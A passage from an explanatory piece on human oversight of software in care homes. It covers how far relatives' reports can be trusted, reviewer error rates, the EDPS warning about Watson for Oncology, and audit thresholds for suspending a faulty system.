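Families can be wrong or have their own interests. A son may exaggerate his father's needs to get more help, or play them down because he wants his father to stay at home. The Dutch participants also expected conflicts between clients who want privacy and relatives who want to monitor their care. The home should therefore ask the resident first where possible, get consent before sharing information, and treat what relatives say as evidence to check.

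A home that relies on families to find errors will also have less accurate records for residents without relatives than for those with attentive relatives. It could use some of the time it saves to have an advocate or a familiar nursing assistant go through the same questions with residents who have no family.

### When is it better to fix the system or stop using it?

All of these measures use staff time on every case, while correcting the software can prevent the error for everyone. The reviewer who catches 60% of wrong outputs leaves 29.5 errors per 1,000. If better working conditions raised her detection rate to 80%, she would leave 19.5. If the developer halved the software's errors, she would leave about 20 without any change to her work. Adding "not known" as an answer to the question about past falls might not halve all the errors, but it would take almost no staff time per resident.

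EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. The developers relied on oncologists to catch these errors, but many oncologists didn't have the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. EDPS says that human review can't make up for a system's inherent flaws, and that authorities should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights.

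A home can decide in advance what would make it stop using a system. For example, it might audit 300 randomly chosen outputs and suspend the software if ten or more were wrong. If the auditor caught every error, the home would suspend software with a 5% error rate about 93% of the time, and software with a 1% error rate almost never. If the home set the threshold after seeing the results, it would be tempted to pick one that let it keep a system it had already paid for.

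A council may also have reason to stop using a drafting tool if checking for omissions takes up most of the time the tool saves, because it then gains little and takes on a new source of error. It might do better to use the tool only for short conversations, or to have social workers dictate their own notes and use the software to tidy them up.

Before withdrawing a system, the home should find out how well staff do without it. Staff make mistakes too, and a nurse working without the model might have rated Mrs Hall as low risk for the same reason it did. A fair comparison would be between nurses who use and check the system and nurses who work without it and spend the checking time with residents.
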